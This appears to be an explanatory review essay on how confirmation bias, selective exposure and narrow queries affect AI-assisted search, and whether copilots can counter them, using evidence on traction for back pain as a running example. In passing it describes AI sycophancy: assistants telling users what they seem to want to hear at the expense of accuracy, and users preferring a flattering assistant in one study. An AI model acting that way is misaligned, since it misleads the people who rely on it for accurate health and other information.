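# Can AI search assistants correct people's preference for agreeable and positive information?

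## Three meanings of "positive information" and the steps of an AI-assisted search

An AI search assistant answers a question in written text, usually after looking up web pages, whereas an older search engine only lists pages. Users bring their existing search habits to the assistant. They tend to ask questions that fit what they already believe, click on results that contain a "yes" answer, and avoid unwelcome news. Because the assistant sits between the person and the pages, its designers have a chance to correct these tendencies or reinforce them.

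Suppose a patient with a sore back types "Does traction help low back pain?" In traction, a motorised pulley or a therapist using their own body weight pulls on the spine to draw neighbouring bones apart. Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, reviewed 32 trials with 2,762 people in *Traction for low-back pain* (2013). The review concluded that traction, alone or alongside other treatment, has little or no impact on pain, daily functioning, overall improvement or return to work.

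This "no" rests on trials found up to August 2012, and the reviewers rated the evidence as very low to moderate in quality. They acknowledged that large new trials could change the estimate in either direction. Researchers in seven of the trials reported side effects, including worse pain and later surgery, so a patient who wrongly concludes "yes" may be physically harmed as well as lose money. The question still suits an experiment because its answer can be checked and the wrong answer sounds sensible. For these reasons, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) used it in *Can You Tell Me?* to test an assistant that coaches its users.

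### Congenial, affirmative, good

Researchers often write that searchers prefer "positive" information. The word covers three different things.

Congenial information supports an attitude, belief or choice that the person already holds. Testimonials for traction are congenial to someone who thinks it works, while the Cochrane review is congenial to a sceptic. An affirmative answer is a "yes" to the question as worded, whether or not the person already believed it. Good news is information the person would be glad to learn is true, again whether or not they already believe it.

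For many patients, the three meanings coincide. Suppose a patient believes traction works, hopes it does because she is afraid of surgery, and asks whether it helps. A page that answers "yes" matches her belief, affirms her question and cheers her up. If she opens only that page, an observer can't tell which of the three attracted her. To find out, an experimenter has to change her belief, her hopes or the wording of her question while keeping the other two the same.

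| Who is searching | Question typed | Congenial answer | Affirmative answer | Good news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes traction works and hopes so | Does traction help low back pain? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doubts that it works but hopes to be wrong | Does traction help low back pain? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Believes it works but dreads the sessions and wants a reason to skip them | Does traction help low back pain? | Yes | Yes | No |
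| Believes it works and hopes so | Is traction useless for low back pain? | No | Yes | No |
| A student with a healthy back and no opinion | Does traction help low back pain? | Neither | Yes | Neither |

The reworded question is the most useful of these cases. The patient's beliefs and hopes haven't changed, but "yes" is now the answer she neither expects nor wants, so if she still leans towards it, the form of the question is the cause. The student's case supports the same point, since a person with no view and no stake can still drift towards "yes", which neither loyalty to a belief nor hope can explain.

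Published studies don't always distinguish these meanings. When Bink and colleagues write that their participants favoured positive information, they mean that participants clicked on "yes" results more than "no" results, which is the affirmative sense. But each question asked whether a treatment helps, so "yes" was also the answer a sick person would hope for. Their click data therefore can't show whether participants preferred affirmative answers or good news.

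Other medical questions separate "yes" answers from good news more clearly. *Belief Dynamics in Web Search*, a study of how people's beliefs change while they search, included the question *Is congestive heart failure a heart attack?*, where a "yes" is hardly good news. Searching moved people's beliefs only slightly, and the changes were more likely to be towards "yes". People's initial beliefs also affected how they searched. Prior belief and the tendency towards "yes" therefore both matter, and a design that removes one could leave the other in place.

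Evidence on good news as such is thinner. In *Push me, pull you*, Shah, Makri and colleagues (2026) interviewed or observed twenty people who used language models to look things up. One of them, reading about psilocybin (the hallucinogen in certain mushrooms), had found alarming stories on Google and much calmer answers from the chatbot. This person admitted that they could have prompted for more extreme examples but chose not to. That looks like avoidance of bad news, but it could equally be good sense, since the Google results included conspiracy theories. Someone already drawn to psilocybin might also like a calm answer because it fits their existing view, as well as because it is pleasant.

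### The tools, and how many people use them

In conversational search, a language model answers in written text over several turns instead of listing pages. The back-pain patient can follow her first question with "what about for sciatica?" and the model will treat it as part of the same exchange. An AI overview is a machine-written answer placed above the ordinary list of results, which many people read without having asked for it. A copilot is an AI assistant placed beside a search to help the user find or judge information. It may supply answers, or it may withhold them and ask the user how she plans to check a page.

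AI search tools are now widely used. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report a February Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults. About four in ten said they use chatbots to search for information, and six in ten said they read the AI summaries in search results. In *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), reported over 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews and over 1 billion for AI Mode, the company's conversational search, though a monthly user may have used the tool only once. Goodwin (2026), in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*, puts AI Mode at 6.8% of searches, based on October data from the web-traffic firm Similarweb. For now, unrequested overviews probably appear in more searches than long conversations do.

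### Five steps from question to belief

An AI-assisted search has five steps. The user words a question, software retrieves pages and writes an answer, and the user then chooses what to open and judges what they read. Each step can go wrong independently of the others.

At the wording step, the user can write a narrow query, meaning a search term or prompt that presumes one side, such as "Benefits of traction for back pain". "Does traction help low back pain?" is fairer, but a yes-or-no question still omits the possibility that nobody knows yet. In *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions*, Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017) asked sixty people about ten treatments and allowed three answers: the treatment helps, it doesn't help, or the evidence is inconclusive.

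At the retrieval step, the software can fetch a lopsided set of pages, partly because it matches words. A search for "health benefits of coriander" shares more words with pages that contain the phrase "health benefits" than with pages that don't, as the psychologist Stafford points out in *Confirmation bias in search*. Newer engines also use language models to match by meaning, which Stafford thinks may bring more balance. When he asked Google whether Sheffield is a safe city, it replied that Sheffield is among the safest major cities in the UK. When he asked whether Sheffield is unsafe, Google ranked it as the most dangerous major city in South Yorkshire, although it is the only major city in that county. But when he posted this, other people tried the same thing and got answers to the two questions that agreed with each other. His few queries show that opposite wordings can get opposite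 answers, but not how often this happens.

Retrieval can also be lopsided when the question is neutral. Pogacar and colleagues cite earlier measurements by White and Hassan on a major search engine, where on average about 81% of the top ten results for a query about a medical treatment reported that the treatment helps, and 7% that it doesn't. Those numbers are about a decade old and describe lists of links, so they don't measure today's assistants. Mostly wrong results can leave even an unbiased searcher worse informed than if they hadn't searched. In the study by Pogacar and colleagues, participants judged treatments correctly 43% of the time with no search results, 23% when eight of ten pages were wrong, and 65% when eight were correct.

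What an assistant writes depends heavily on what it retrieved. Most assistants that search the web use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches passages and gives them to a language model to write from, so that the model doesn't have to rely only on its training. For example, the AI overview that Bink and colleagues built collected the short snippets that accompany search results and passed them to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote a reply to the query. If eight of the ten snippets favour traction, a faithful summary will too. The summary will also make the question look more settled than the list did, because the reader sees one paragraph instead of ten sources that may disagree.

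The model can add its own slant when it writes the answer. One such slant is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear at the expense of accuracy. A patient who writes "my physio swears by traction, it does help, doesn't it?" signals that they hope for a yes. Stafford suspects that commercial sycophancy may cancel whatever balance language models bring to retrieval.

Then the user chooses which pages to open, and she can pick the ones that agree with her. Psychologists use the term selective exposure for choosing to see congenial information more often than uncongenial information. If she already has a written answer, she may also open nothing. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports Reuters Institute survey figures showing that 4% of people always or often click from chatbots to original sources, compared with 19% for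 search engines. The figures are for news, and part of the gap exists because fewer people get news from chatbots. Still, when users don't click, a balanced set of links achieves very little, so the text of the answer has to be balanced.

At the last step, the user can misjudge what she has read through biased assimilation, which means judging evidence more favourably when it agrees with one's view. A careful, non-committal answer is easy to misjudge in this way. One participant in Shah and colleagues' study asked ChatGPT whether raising interest rates curbs inflation, and felt that the answer had confirmed their doubts, although it had not taken a side. For the traction question, an answer such as "evidence is limited, though some patients report relief" would be accurate enough, but someone who already believes in traction could read it as a "yes".

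Confirmation bias covers the tendencies to seek, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Stafford, a self-described purist, would reserve the term for seeking. The bias can affect anything the user does in a search, and conversational search involves the user repeatedly because each answer prompts the next question. Goodwin reports that the average number of prompts per session has more than doubled since January. A slant in the first question therefore has more chances to grow than it had in a single search, though good answers also have more chances to undo it.

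### Steering, teaching, and the reason for the bias

Designers can intervene in two broad ways, with nudges or boosts. A nudge steers behaviour by changing how choices are presented, without removing any options. Examples are moving the Cochrane review to the top of the list and suggesting "traction compared with sham treatment" as the next query. A boost teaches a skill that the person can go on using without help, such as lateral reading, which means leaving a page to find out what others have written about its source. A copilot can deliver either. The benefit of a re-ranked list ends when the patient stops using the tool, whereas she should retain at least some of what she learned about lateral reading. But boosts require more effort, and she came for a quick answer about her back.

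Which of them should work depends on why she was heading for the wrong answer. She may be defending a belief, perhaps because she has already paid for six sessions and a "no" would make her feel foolish. Or she may have had no wish to defend anything and simply typed the idea she had in mind. Psychologists call this second pattern positive testing, which means checking an idea by looking for cases where it would be true. To find out whether traction helps, it seems natural to look for people it has helped. The two patterns can look the same from outside, with the same narrow query, the same click and the same mistaken belief.

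An unnoticed habit and the defence of a belief need different remedies. If the trouble is habit, the fix can be simple. The assistant could run the opposite search itself and write from both sets of pages, or the user could learn Stafford's advice to ask whether the opposite is true. She has no reason to resist, since she never meant to look at only one side. If she is defending a belief, the same broader answer corrects the wording and the retrieval, but she still has to judge the evidence. She can seize on the one favourable sentence. She can dismiss the Cochrane review because its evidence stops in 2012, a real weakness that she would have forgiven in a review that agreed with her. Lessons in evaluating sources might even sharpen her objections to the unwelcome ones. She can also switch to a more agreeable assistant.

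Both explanations could hold for the same person, with habit affecting what they ask and motive affecting how they judge the answer. The two are easiest to tell apart when an assistant gives good evidence from both sides to someone who asked about only one. Someone who merely asked narrowly should then move towards the evidence, while someone with something to protect should move less, or not at all.

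## Why people prefer information that agrees with them

Social psychologist Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance became the classic explanation of why people avoid evidence against things they have committed to. According to the theory, people feel discomfort when two of their thoughts conflict. A patient who has paid for six sessions of traction, for example, would be uncomfortable thinking that traction does nothing. She can't undo the payment, so the easiest way to relieve the discomfort is to read pages that support traction and skip the Cochrane review that contradicts them. The theory implies that people prefer information that agrees with them once they have made a commitment, so the same review would not have bothered her a week before she booked.

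Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, tried to explain how a wish can change the beliefs of someone who thinks she is reasonable. Kunda distinguished accuracy goals, which aim at the right conclusion whatever it is, from directional goals, which aim at a particular conclusion. The defence motive is directional, because the person wants to conclude that she was right. Kunda proposed that a directional goal affects which memories and rules of reasoning come to mind. The patient remembers a cousin who improved after traction, adds that her physio recommends it, and builds a case that she thinks would persuade an outsider. She doesn't notice that she would have remembered other things if she had wanted the other answer. Kunda, borrowing a phrase from earlier psychologists, calls this an "illusion of objectivity".

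People's need for a plausible justification also limits the bias. Kunda writes that people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits", and they often accept unwelcome conclusions when the arguments are strong. They are most likely to give up a belief when they can no longer justify it.

Kunda also reviewed experiments on the accuracy motive, the wish to be correct whatever the answer. Researchers gave people more reason to avoid a wrong judgement without making any particular judgement more attractive, for example by telling them they would have to justify themselves to others. People then relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. But in experiments by Philip Tetlock, the warning worked only if people heard it before they saw the evidence. It had no effect if they heard it after the evidence but before the judgement. Careful thought helps only people who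 have a better method to switch to, and trying harder can make judgements worse. For example, people who expected to justify their predictions let irrelevant details sway them more.

### Choosing among labelled articles

Psychologists usually test whether people prefer information that agrees with them by first asking participants to report a view or behavior, or make a decision. Participants might give their view on abortion, say whether they smoke, or decide whether a store should renew its manager's contract. They then choose what to read from a list of article titles or short summaries, half supporting their position and half opposing it. In an early version by Adams (1961), mothers said whether genes or environment mattered more in child development and then chose between speeches on each side. Most chose the speech that agreed with them.

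Early results were mixed. In 1965 Jonathan Freedman and David Sears reviewed 14 reports and found that experiments with a free choice contradicted the theory as often as they supported it. They accepted that people mostly encounter agreeable information in daily life, but thought this could be because friends and familiar newspapers tend to share one's views. They called this de facto selective exposure. For example, a patient who hears about traction only from a clinic that sells it gets one-sided information without having rejected opposing information.

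Hart, Albarracín and colleagues pooled 91 studies from 67 reports in their meta-analysis, *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (2009). They divided the studies into 300 separate groups, with just under 8,000 participants in total. They included only studies that offered material from both sides, so a one-sided environment can't explain the bias they found. Such an environment can still add to the bias outside the laboratory, where most health pages may favour the treatment someone is searching for.

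The average preference for congenial information was d = 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.39. The statistic d expresses a difference in standard deviations, which is hard to picture, so it helps to convert it into odds:

ln(odds ratio) = d × π/√3

The factor π/√3, about 1.81, is the standard deviation of the standard logistic distribution, which underlies log-odds. Multiplying 0.36 by 1.81 gives 0.65, and raising e to that power gives odds of about 1.92 to 1. In a choice between one congenial and one uncongenial article, people would pick the congenial one about two times in three (1.92 out of 2.92), compared with one in two by chance. When people can tick as many articles as they like, 1.92 is the odds of ticking a congenial article divided by the odds of ticking an uncongenial one. For example, if a fifth of people tick a given uncongenial article, about a third will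 tick its congenial counterpart.

The average reported by Hart and colleagues shows a real preference for agreeable information, but people still often choose information that disagrees with them. The average applies only when a label tells readers which side each article takes. Hart and colleagues left out experiments on positive testing, in which people ask questions that look for a "yes", because such questions can still get a "no". Their average therefore measures how people choose among links once they know what the links will say. It can't show why someone typed a one-sided query.

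The participants also lacked variety, since 84% of the groups consisted entirely of university students and nearly all the groups came from North America or Germany. The few groups that included non-students showed a larger preference (0.66, compared with 0.35 for the student groups), so the average may understate the tendency in older people with more settled views.

### What strengthens or reverses the preference

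The 300 results varied far more than chance would allow. If people prefer agreeable information because they are defending their views, the preference should be stronger when they have more to defend. Hart and colleagues tested this across all the groups, then again using only studies that varied the factor being tested. The table gives the second set of results, which other differences between studies are less likely to distort. The percentages convert each d into how often people would pick the article that agrees with them when choosing between one from each side.

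| What varied | Stronger preference for congenial articles | Weaker or reversed preference |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to the view | High: 0.43 (69%) | Low: 0.15 (57%) |
| Link to the person's lasting values | Strong: 0.80 (81%) | Weak: 0.33 (65%) |
| Closed-mindedness | High: 0.69 (78%) | Low: 0.11 (55%) |
| Confidence in the view | Low: 0.53 (72%) | High: 0.19 (59%) |
| Quality of the congenial articles | High: 0.55 (73%) | Low: −0.01 (50%) |
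| Quality of the uncongenial articles | High: 0.38 (67%) | Low: 0.13 (56%) |
| Which side is more useful for the task | Congenial: 0.54 (73%) | Uncongenial: −0.39 (33%) |

Moderate commitment fell in between, at 0.24. The rows for values and closed-mindedness have little data, comparing only six groups with six others. Across all 300 groups, the gap for values was smaller (0.51 against 0.24) but still clear.

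Commitment to a view strengthens people's preference for information that agrees with it, while confidence in the view weakens that preference. A patient who has paid for the sessions but secretly doubts them has much more to fear from reading critics than one who is sure she can answer their criticisms. On this evidence, patients who are committed but unsure are the hardest case for a copilot.

The results on information quality also favour the defence explanation. Hart and colleagues judged quality by the source, so on a financial decision an economics professor counted as high quality and a 15-year-old student as low. The preference for congenial material was larger when the opposing source was an expert, although a person who only wanted the truth should be especially keen to read an expert who disagrees. Across all groups, the preference disappeared when the sources were poor, but this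 may be because people have little reason to prefer one bad article to another.

Usefulness was the only factor that clearly reversed the preference. Canon (1964) told some participants to expect a debate and others to expect to explain their own view. Among confident participants, those expecting a debate preferred articles that disagreed with them (d = −0.55), while those expecting to explain their view preferred articles that agreed (d = 0.32). Freedman (1965) repeated the experiment and found the same reversal, at about half the size.

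Hart and colleagues count usefulness as evidence for the accuracy motive, but people may read unwelcome material because it is useful without being willing to learn from it. A debater, for example, can read the other side's best arguments in order to beat them and end up more attached to her own view.

Purer tests gave less evidence that wanting to be accurate reduces the preference for agreeable information. The preference was no smaller when the issue had real consequences for participants, such as a prize for a correct choice or a risk to their health (0.39 against 0.35). High stakes may make people want the truth, but they also make unwelcome information more frightening. The studies closest to the case of a patient searching about her own back are those of smokers. In four experiments by Brock and Balloun (1967), smokers' preference for agreeable material ranged from 0.74 to 1.21, while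 non-smokers' ranged from −0.06 to 0.42. Feather (1963) found almost no preference in either group.

The factors linked to defence together explained about 13% of the variation between groups, and those linked to accuracy explained another 7%, leaving most of the variation unexplained.

### Defence, or trust in agreeable sources?

Festinger's theory combines two behaviours that need not go together, seeking support and avoiding challenge. *Echo chambers online?* (Garrett, 2009) tested them separately with 727 readers recruited through two partisan American news sites, the left-leaning AlterNet and the right-leaning WorldNetDaily. Each reader saw summaries of five current stories on an issue they cared about and ticked those they wanted to read. They then had 15 minutes to read them while software recorded the time they spent. Readers were more likely to tick a story if they expected it to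 support their opinion, and only marginally less likely to tick it if they expected a challenge. Both effects were modest. Once they had opened a story, readers spent longer on it if it contained opposing views, rather than abandoning it.

This is good news for a designer who wants to put both sides into one answer, because even partisans will read it. But Garrett points out that readers may have spent the extra minutes finding fault, so longer reading doesn't show that they were open-minded.

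In *Cognitive Dissonance or Credibility?*, Metzger, Hartsell and Flanagin (2020) doubt that discomfort plays much part in this preference. They showed people an online news source that agreed with them, challenged them or gave a balanced account, and then measured their discomfort, which earlier researchers had mostly assumed without measuring. The challenging source produced slightly more discomfort, but the overall level was low. People rated agreeable and neutral sources as more credible than challenging ones. Someone who sincerely wants the truth will choose the source she trusts, and if she trusts sources that share her views, her choices will look defensive. Kunda describes a similar argument by critics in the 1970s, that a self-serving conclusion may simply seem more plausible to someone because of her prior beliefs.

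Studies of how confident people are in their views help to decide between these explanations. Hart and colleagues found that people prefer agreeable sources more when they are less certain. Schweiger and Cress (2019) found a similar pattern, contrary to their expectations, among 226 German adults searching for information about depression treatment. Participants with low confidence in their arguments chose more blog posts that matched their existing attitude to antidepressants or psychotherapy. This second result is only a correlation, because the exercise meant to raise or lower confidence failed to do so. Still, both results fit the idea that people are defending their beliefs better than the idea that they trust sources that agree with them. If trust were the reason, the most certain people should have the strongest preference for agreeable sources.

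Festinger's theory also predicts that the bias begins with the decision. Chaxel, Russo and Kerimi (2013), in *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation*, tested this with purchases such as a camera and a stay at a resort hotel. Participants showed which way they were leaning by moving an unmarked slider, so that they wouldn't feel they had already decided, and then picked user reviews to read. In three experiments, they showed no preference before deciding for reviews that supported their leaning. The third experiment also followed them past the decision, and the preference appeared after they had chosen. Their evaluation of the reviews was biased both before and after the decision. Other researchers have found biased search before the decision, but several of them asked for a "preliminary decision", which may itself commit people.

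People's preference for information that agrees with them is separate from their wish to avoid bad news. In *Miserable But Validated* (Hillman, 2024), participants chose between a gloomy article that agreed with their beliefs and a cheerful one that contradicted them. They leaned towards the gloomy article, even though they expected it to lower their mood. The preference was stronger when other people had rejected their view or when they had been left out in a computer game.

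Hart and colleagues found no sign that null results had gone unpublished. Small studies with small effects weren't missing from their plots, and the seven groups from unpublished theses showed a larger preference than the published ones (1.00 against 0.35). But only 15 of the 300 groups came from theses or other unpublished papers. Their search for studies also ended in February 2008, before psychologists began repeating one another's experiments on a large scale.

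Some findings about what changes this preference have failed to replicate, though these failures don't challenge the average of 0.36. FORRT's *Threat, Authoritarianism, and Selective Exposure to Information*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat a 2005 finding that threat makes authoritarian people more selective. Klebba and Winter (2024) used different threats and online material, and did not replicate it. FORRT's *Self-regulation and selective exposure* also records a failure to replicate the finding that depleted self-control increases the bias. Fischer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2008) found that people preferred articles that agreed with them when they saw ten, but articles that disagreed when they saw two. FORRT's *Selective exposure and information quantity* lists one failed and one successful replication of that result, which matters for assistants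 because they often show a couple of links where a search engine shows ten.

### Judging evidence after reading it

When an assistant presents both sides in its answer, users no longer choose what to read by its label, but they may still rate evidence they agree with more highly, a tendency called biased assimilation. The best-known experiment on this is Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). They selected 48 Stanford students, half of them strong supporters of the death penalty and half strong opponents, and gave each student two invented studies, one concluding that executions deter murder and the other that they don't. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the quality of the pro-deterrence study at 1.5 and the other at −1.6. Opponents rated the pro-deterrence study at −2.1 and the other at −0.3. Afterwards, supporters said they had become 1.5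 points more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents said they had become 1.7 points less favourable.

The experiment's claim that people rate agreeable evidence more highly has held up well, unlike its other claim. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure with 118 people online and found nearly the same gaps in ratings. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, showed that the gap arises because people spend longer on arguments that contradict their beliefs, search harder for refutations and so judge those arguments weaker. Garrett's slow readers may also have been searching for refutations.

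The claim that mixed evidence drives people further apart has much weaker support. Lord and colleagues asked the students how far their views had moved, which people judge poorly. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found polarisation on the death penalty when they relied on self-reported change. But Guess and Coppock note that no replication has found polarisation by measuring attitudes before and after. Kuhn and Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), conclude that true polarisation happens but is infrequent.

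Guess and Coppock object on more basic grounds that every student in the original experiment read both studies, so there was no comparison group for measuring the effect of either one. When they randomly gave people different mixtures of evidence, both supporters and opponents shifted their views toward the evidence they received. Someone can rate a study as poor and still change their view a little because of it.

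A gap in ratings can arise without people defending their beliefs, because a result that contradicts a great deal of earlier evidence deserves closer scrutiny. In *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue that even polarisation is consistent with an unbiased evaluation of evidence.

In the 1979 experiment, students first saw only a study's result, and both supporters and opponents of the death penalty reported moving towards it. Supporters who read that executions don't deter moved 0.7 points against the death penalty. They then read about the study's methods, a critic's objections and the researchers' reply, and ended up saying the study had left them 0.7 points more in favour. The extra material gave them the justifications that, in Kunda's account, people need before they can believe what they want. The online replication didn't show the same early movement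 towards unwelcome results, so this evidence is only suggestive. Still, an assistant that lists the limitations of every source, as a careful one should, may give committed readers reasons to dismiss results they dislike.

### Predictions for copilots

Almost none of this research involved AI. The following predictions are inferences from the motivational account, and results from working copilots could contradict them.

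1. Encouraging users to be accurate should help only when the challenging material also looks useful to them. A link headed "The case against traction" should attract fewer committed patients than "What to ask your physio before paying for more sessions", even if both lead to the Cochrane review. The encouragement should also come before the answer, since Tetlock's warnings failed once people had seen the evidence. And the wording matters. Chaxel and colleagues describe a proposal by Fischer and Greitemeyer that people who aim for a good decision search more evenly, while people who aim for the best pieces of information treat agreement as a sign of quality and search less evenly. "Pick the most reliable source" could then make things worse.

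2. Bias should grow with commitment and, less certainly, with threat. The same copilot should do more for a patient who is still deciding whether to book than for one halfway through the course. The evidence on threat is mixed. Hillman found that rejection strengthened the preference, but in the meta-analysis people who had just met a challenge were no more biased than people who had met neither challenge nor support (0.27 against 0.38). People who had just received support were less biased, at 0.16, though that difference disappeared in the studies that varied it directly. An assistant might still do well to begin with whatever the user has got right.

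3. Showing people the other side should achieve little where they discount it. Guess and Coppock's results suggest that even committed users should still move slightly towards the evidence, so a backlash would be a surprise.

4. People should prefer assistants that agree with them. This prediction already has some direct support. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant and then chose which they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic one won 54.6% of the choices, where chance would give a third. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Part of its appeal may therefore be its manner, which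 a designer could keep while removing the flattery.

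## How existing beliefs shape the question

In the experiments on labelled articles, the researcher chose which articles to list. A real searcher first chooses a question, which determines the pages she can pick from. If she types "benefits of traction for back pain", she may be protecting a belief, or she may merely be positive testing, which means looking for cases that fit an idea she has in mind.

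### Testing an idea by looking for a "yes"

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, gave 29 psychology students the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them that these followed a simple rule. To discover the rule, the students wrote down sets of three numbers, and after each set Wason told them whether it followed the rule. They were to announce the rule only when highly confident. The rule was that the numbers increase.

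One student tried 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5. Wason told her that all four sets fit his rule, so she announced that each number is two more than the last. The actual rule was that the numbers increase. Every set that goes up in twos fits that rule too, so testing more of them couldn't have exposed her mistake. She needed to try a set she expected to fail, such as 2, 4, 7. Only six of the 29 students got the rule right the first time they announced one. Those six had tried eight sets on average, compared with 3.7 for the 22 students who announced a wrong rule first.

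These students had no reason to prefer one rule over another, and many recovered quickly. Of the 13 who announced exactly one wrong rule, ten got it right on their next attempt. But in more than half of cases, the first set students tried after a wrong announcement still fitted the rule Wason had just rejected, and three students announced the same rule again in different words. People can evidently stick to an idea they have no stake in, so persistence alone doesn't prove that someone is defending a belief.

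Wason saw a failure of scientific thinking here. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, replied that positive testing is often the best way to find out that you are wrong, and that Wason had built a task in which it couldn't work. Their argument depends on how common the thing being tested for is. Suppose that 10 foods out of 100 trigger a woman's migraines. She suspects 10 foods and is right about six of them. If she eats a food she suspects, she has a 4 in 10 chance of discovering a mistake. If she eats one she thinks is safe, her chance is only 4 in 90. In general, when a hypothesis picks out about as many cases as there really are,

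z⁺ = z⁻ × (1 − p)/p

where p is the share of all cases that have the property, z⁺ is the chance that a positive test exposes an error, and z⁻ is the chance that a negative test does. In the migraine example, p is 0.1, so positive tests are nine times as likely to expose an error. They have the advantage whenever p is below one half, and Klayman and Ha argue that most things people investigate are rare in this sense. People may test positively without knowing any of this, simply because the habit usually serves them well.

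The habit misleads people when the outcome is common. Back pain often improves without treatment, so imagine 200 patients, half of whom have traction, with these invented results:

| | Improved | Did not improve |
|---|---|---|
| Had traction | 70 | 30 |
| Had no traction | 70 | 30 |

Traction did nothing for these patients. But someone who thinks traction is what makes backs recover will naturally ask people who had it, and seven in ten will tell her they got better. Each conversation has a 30% chance of contradicting her idea. That chance would be 70% if she asked untreated patients, since seven in ten of them recovered without traction, but they don't seem relevant to her question.

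A search engine can make this worse. Wason could always say no when his students proposed a set of numbers, and 30 of the 100 traction patients would also say no. But if the patient types "traction success stories", the engine looks for pages that match those words and leaves out most of the 30. Her test is then much less likely to prove her wrong, even though her approach would be reasonable outside a search box.

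Klayman and Ha also describe a version of Wason's task that people found much easier. Ryan Tweney and colleagues told participants that each set of numbers was either a "DAX" or a "MED", rather than that it did or didn't follow the rule. People still tested examples they expected to fit their idea, but now they had two ideas and tested examples of each. Designers of search assistants could use the same approach. A user may not think of trying to refute "caffeine is healthy", but she can easily look up the benefits and then the risks.

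### From belief to query and back to belief

In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (2025), Leung and Urminsky tested whether people's existing beliefs shape their search terms. They asked 768 people for their beliefs on six topics, such as whether caffeine is healthy and whether gas prices will rise. Each person then wrote a search term to learn more about the topic. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis rated which way each term leaned, and Leung and Urminsky counted a term as narrow if it leaned either way. In another study, 713 people named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about and wrote a search term for it.

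On every topic, people's search terms leaned towards what they already believed, but the relationship was weak. A correlation of 0.13 means that belief accounts for under 2% of the variation in the direction of the terms, and 0.34 means about 12%. Most people wrote a neutral term. The correlation was highest when people picked their own food or drink, so the figures for the topics that Leung and Urminsky chose may understate the relationship in everyday searching. People also write narrow terms outside experiments. Of the 73 most common Google searches about caffeine, 26% leaned one way.

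In six studies with 1,658 people, Leung and Urminsky tested how a narrow search term affects the person who uses it. They randomly assigned each person one of two opposite terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". People searched Google for that term and then gave their opinion. Random assignment should have made the two groups' earlier beliefs about equal, so any later difference comes from the search. The table shows these results alongside the correlations. Its last two columns give the gap in later belief between people with opposite terms, in standard deviations (d).

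| Topic | Correlation of belief with query | Narrow queries | Gap after Google results | Gap after a ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine and health | 0.13 | 25% | 1.08 | 0.1 (doubtful) |
| Future gas prices | 0.23 | 16% | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Future crime rates | 0.13 | 9% | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Nuclear energy | 0.19 | 17% | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Coronavirus and the economy | 0.24 | 34% | 0.50 | not tested |
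| Bitcoin and society | 0.21 | 13% | 0.69 | not tested |
| A food or drink of the person's choice | 0.34 | not given | 0.35 (recalculated) | not tested |

Some of these gaps are large, but everyone in the two groups being compared used a slanted term, and few people write one unprompted. The gaps show how much a narrow question can harm the person who asks it. The average harm across all searchers must be much smaller.

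People might also have changed their beliefs because the assigned search term hinted at what the researchers wanted to hear. Leung and Urminsky tested this by showing 251 people the same caffeine results under three different search terms. Beliefs didn't differ by term, so the results must have caused the change.

The reported effect size for the food and drink study needs a correction. In that study, 674 people wrote their own search terms, but a custom search engine secretly showed them results for either the benefits or the risks of the food they had named. People who saw the benefits rated the food 4.30 for healthiness on average, against 3.62 for those who saw the risks. Leung and Urminsky print d = 1.97 for this difference, which would be a very large effect. But their test statistic, t(672) = 4.51, implies a real but modest effect, with a d of about 0.35, because d is roughly 2t/√672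 when the two groups are similar in size. The printed number is probably the standard deviation, since dividing the difference of 0.68 by 1.97 also gives 0.35.

The ChatGPT column comes from 774 people who each read one answer that ChatGPT 3.5 had written to a narrow prompt. The answers mentioned the other side, and the one about caffeine's benefits, for example, warned of insomnia and a fast heartbeat. People still moved in the direction of the prompt, so a sentence of balance at the end of a slanted answer doesn't cancel the slant. The caffeine result is unusable as published because one of its two reported numbers must be wrong. The paper gives d = 0.1 with a p-value below 0.001, but with about 190 people per topic, a d that small would give a p-value of around 0.5. Leung and Urminsky did find the caffeine effect again with Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing. That system broadened queries by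 itself, for example turning "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons", but not consistently.

In another study, 751 people rated their beliefs about caffeine, wrote a search term and then searched Google, using either their own term or the two-sided "caffeine health benefits and risks". Earlier beliefs predicted later beliefs in both groups, but slightly less strongly among people who used the two-sided term (a slope of 0.55 against 0.64, p = 0.029 for the difference). Among people who used their own term, the direction of the term accounted for only a small part of this link (0.045), so their earlier beliefs persisted mostly for other reasons. That isn't necessarily a bias, because one search about coffee is weak evidence compared with years of drinking it.

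In the other study, 346 students at a Dutch university searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, then chose an energy drink to take home. Of those who searched for benefits, 52% took the caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those who searched for risks. The stakes were low, but a choice of what to drink is better evidence than a rating on a scale.

### Habit or motive?

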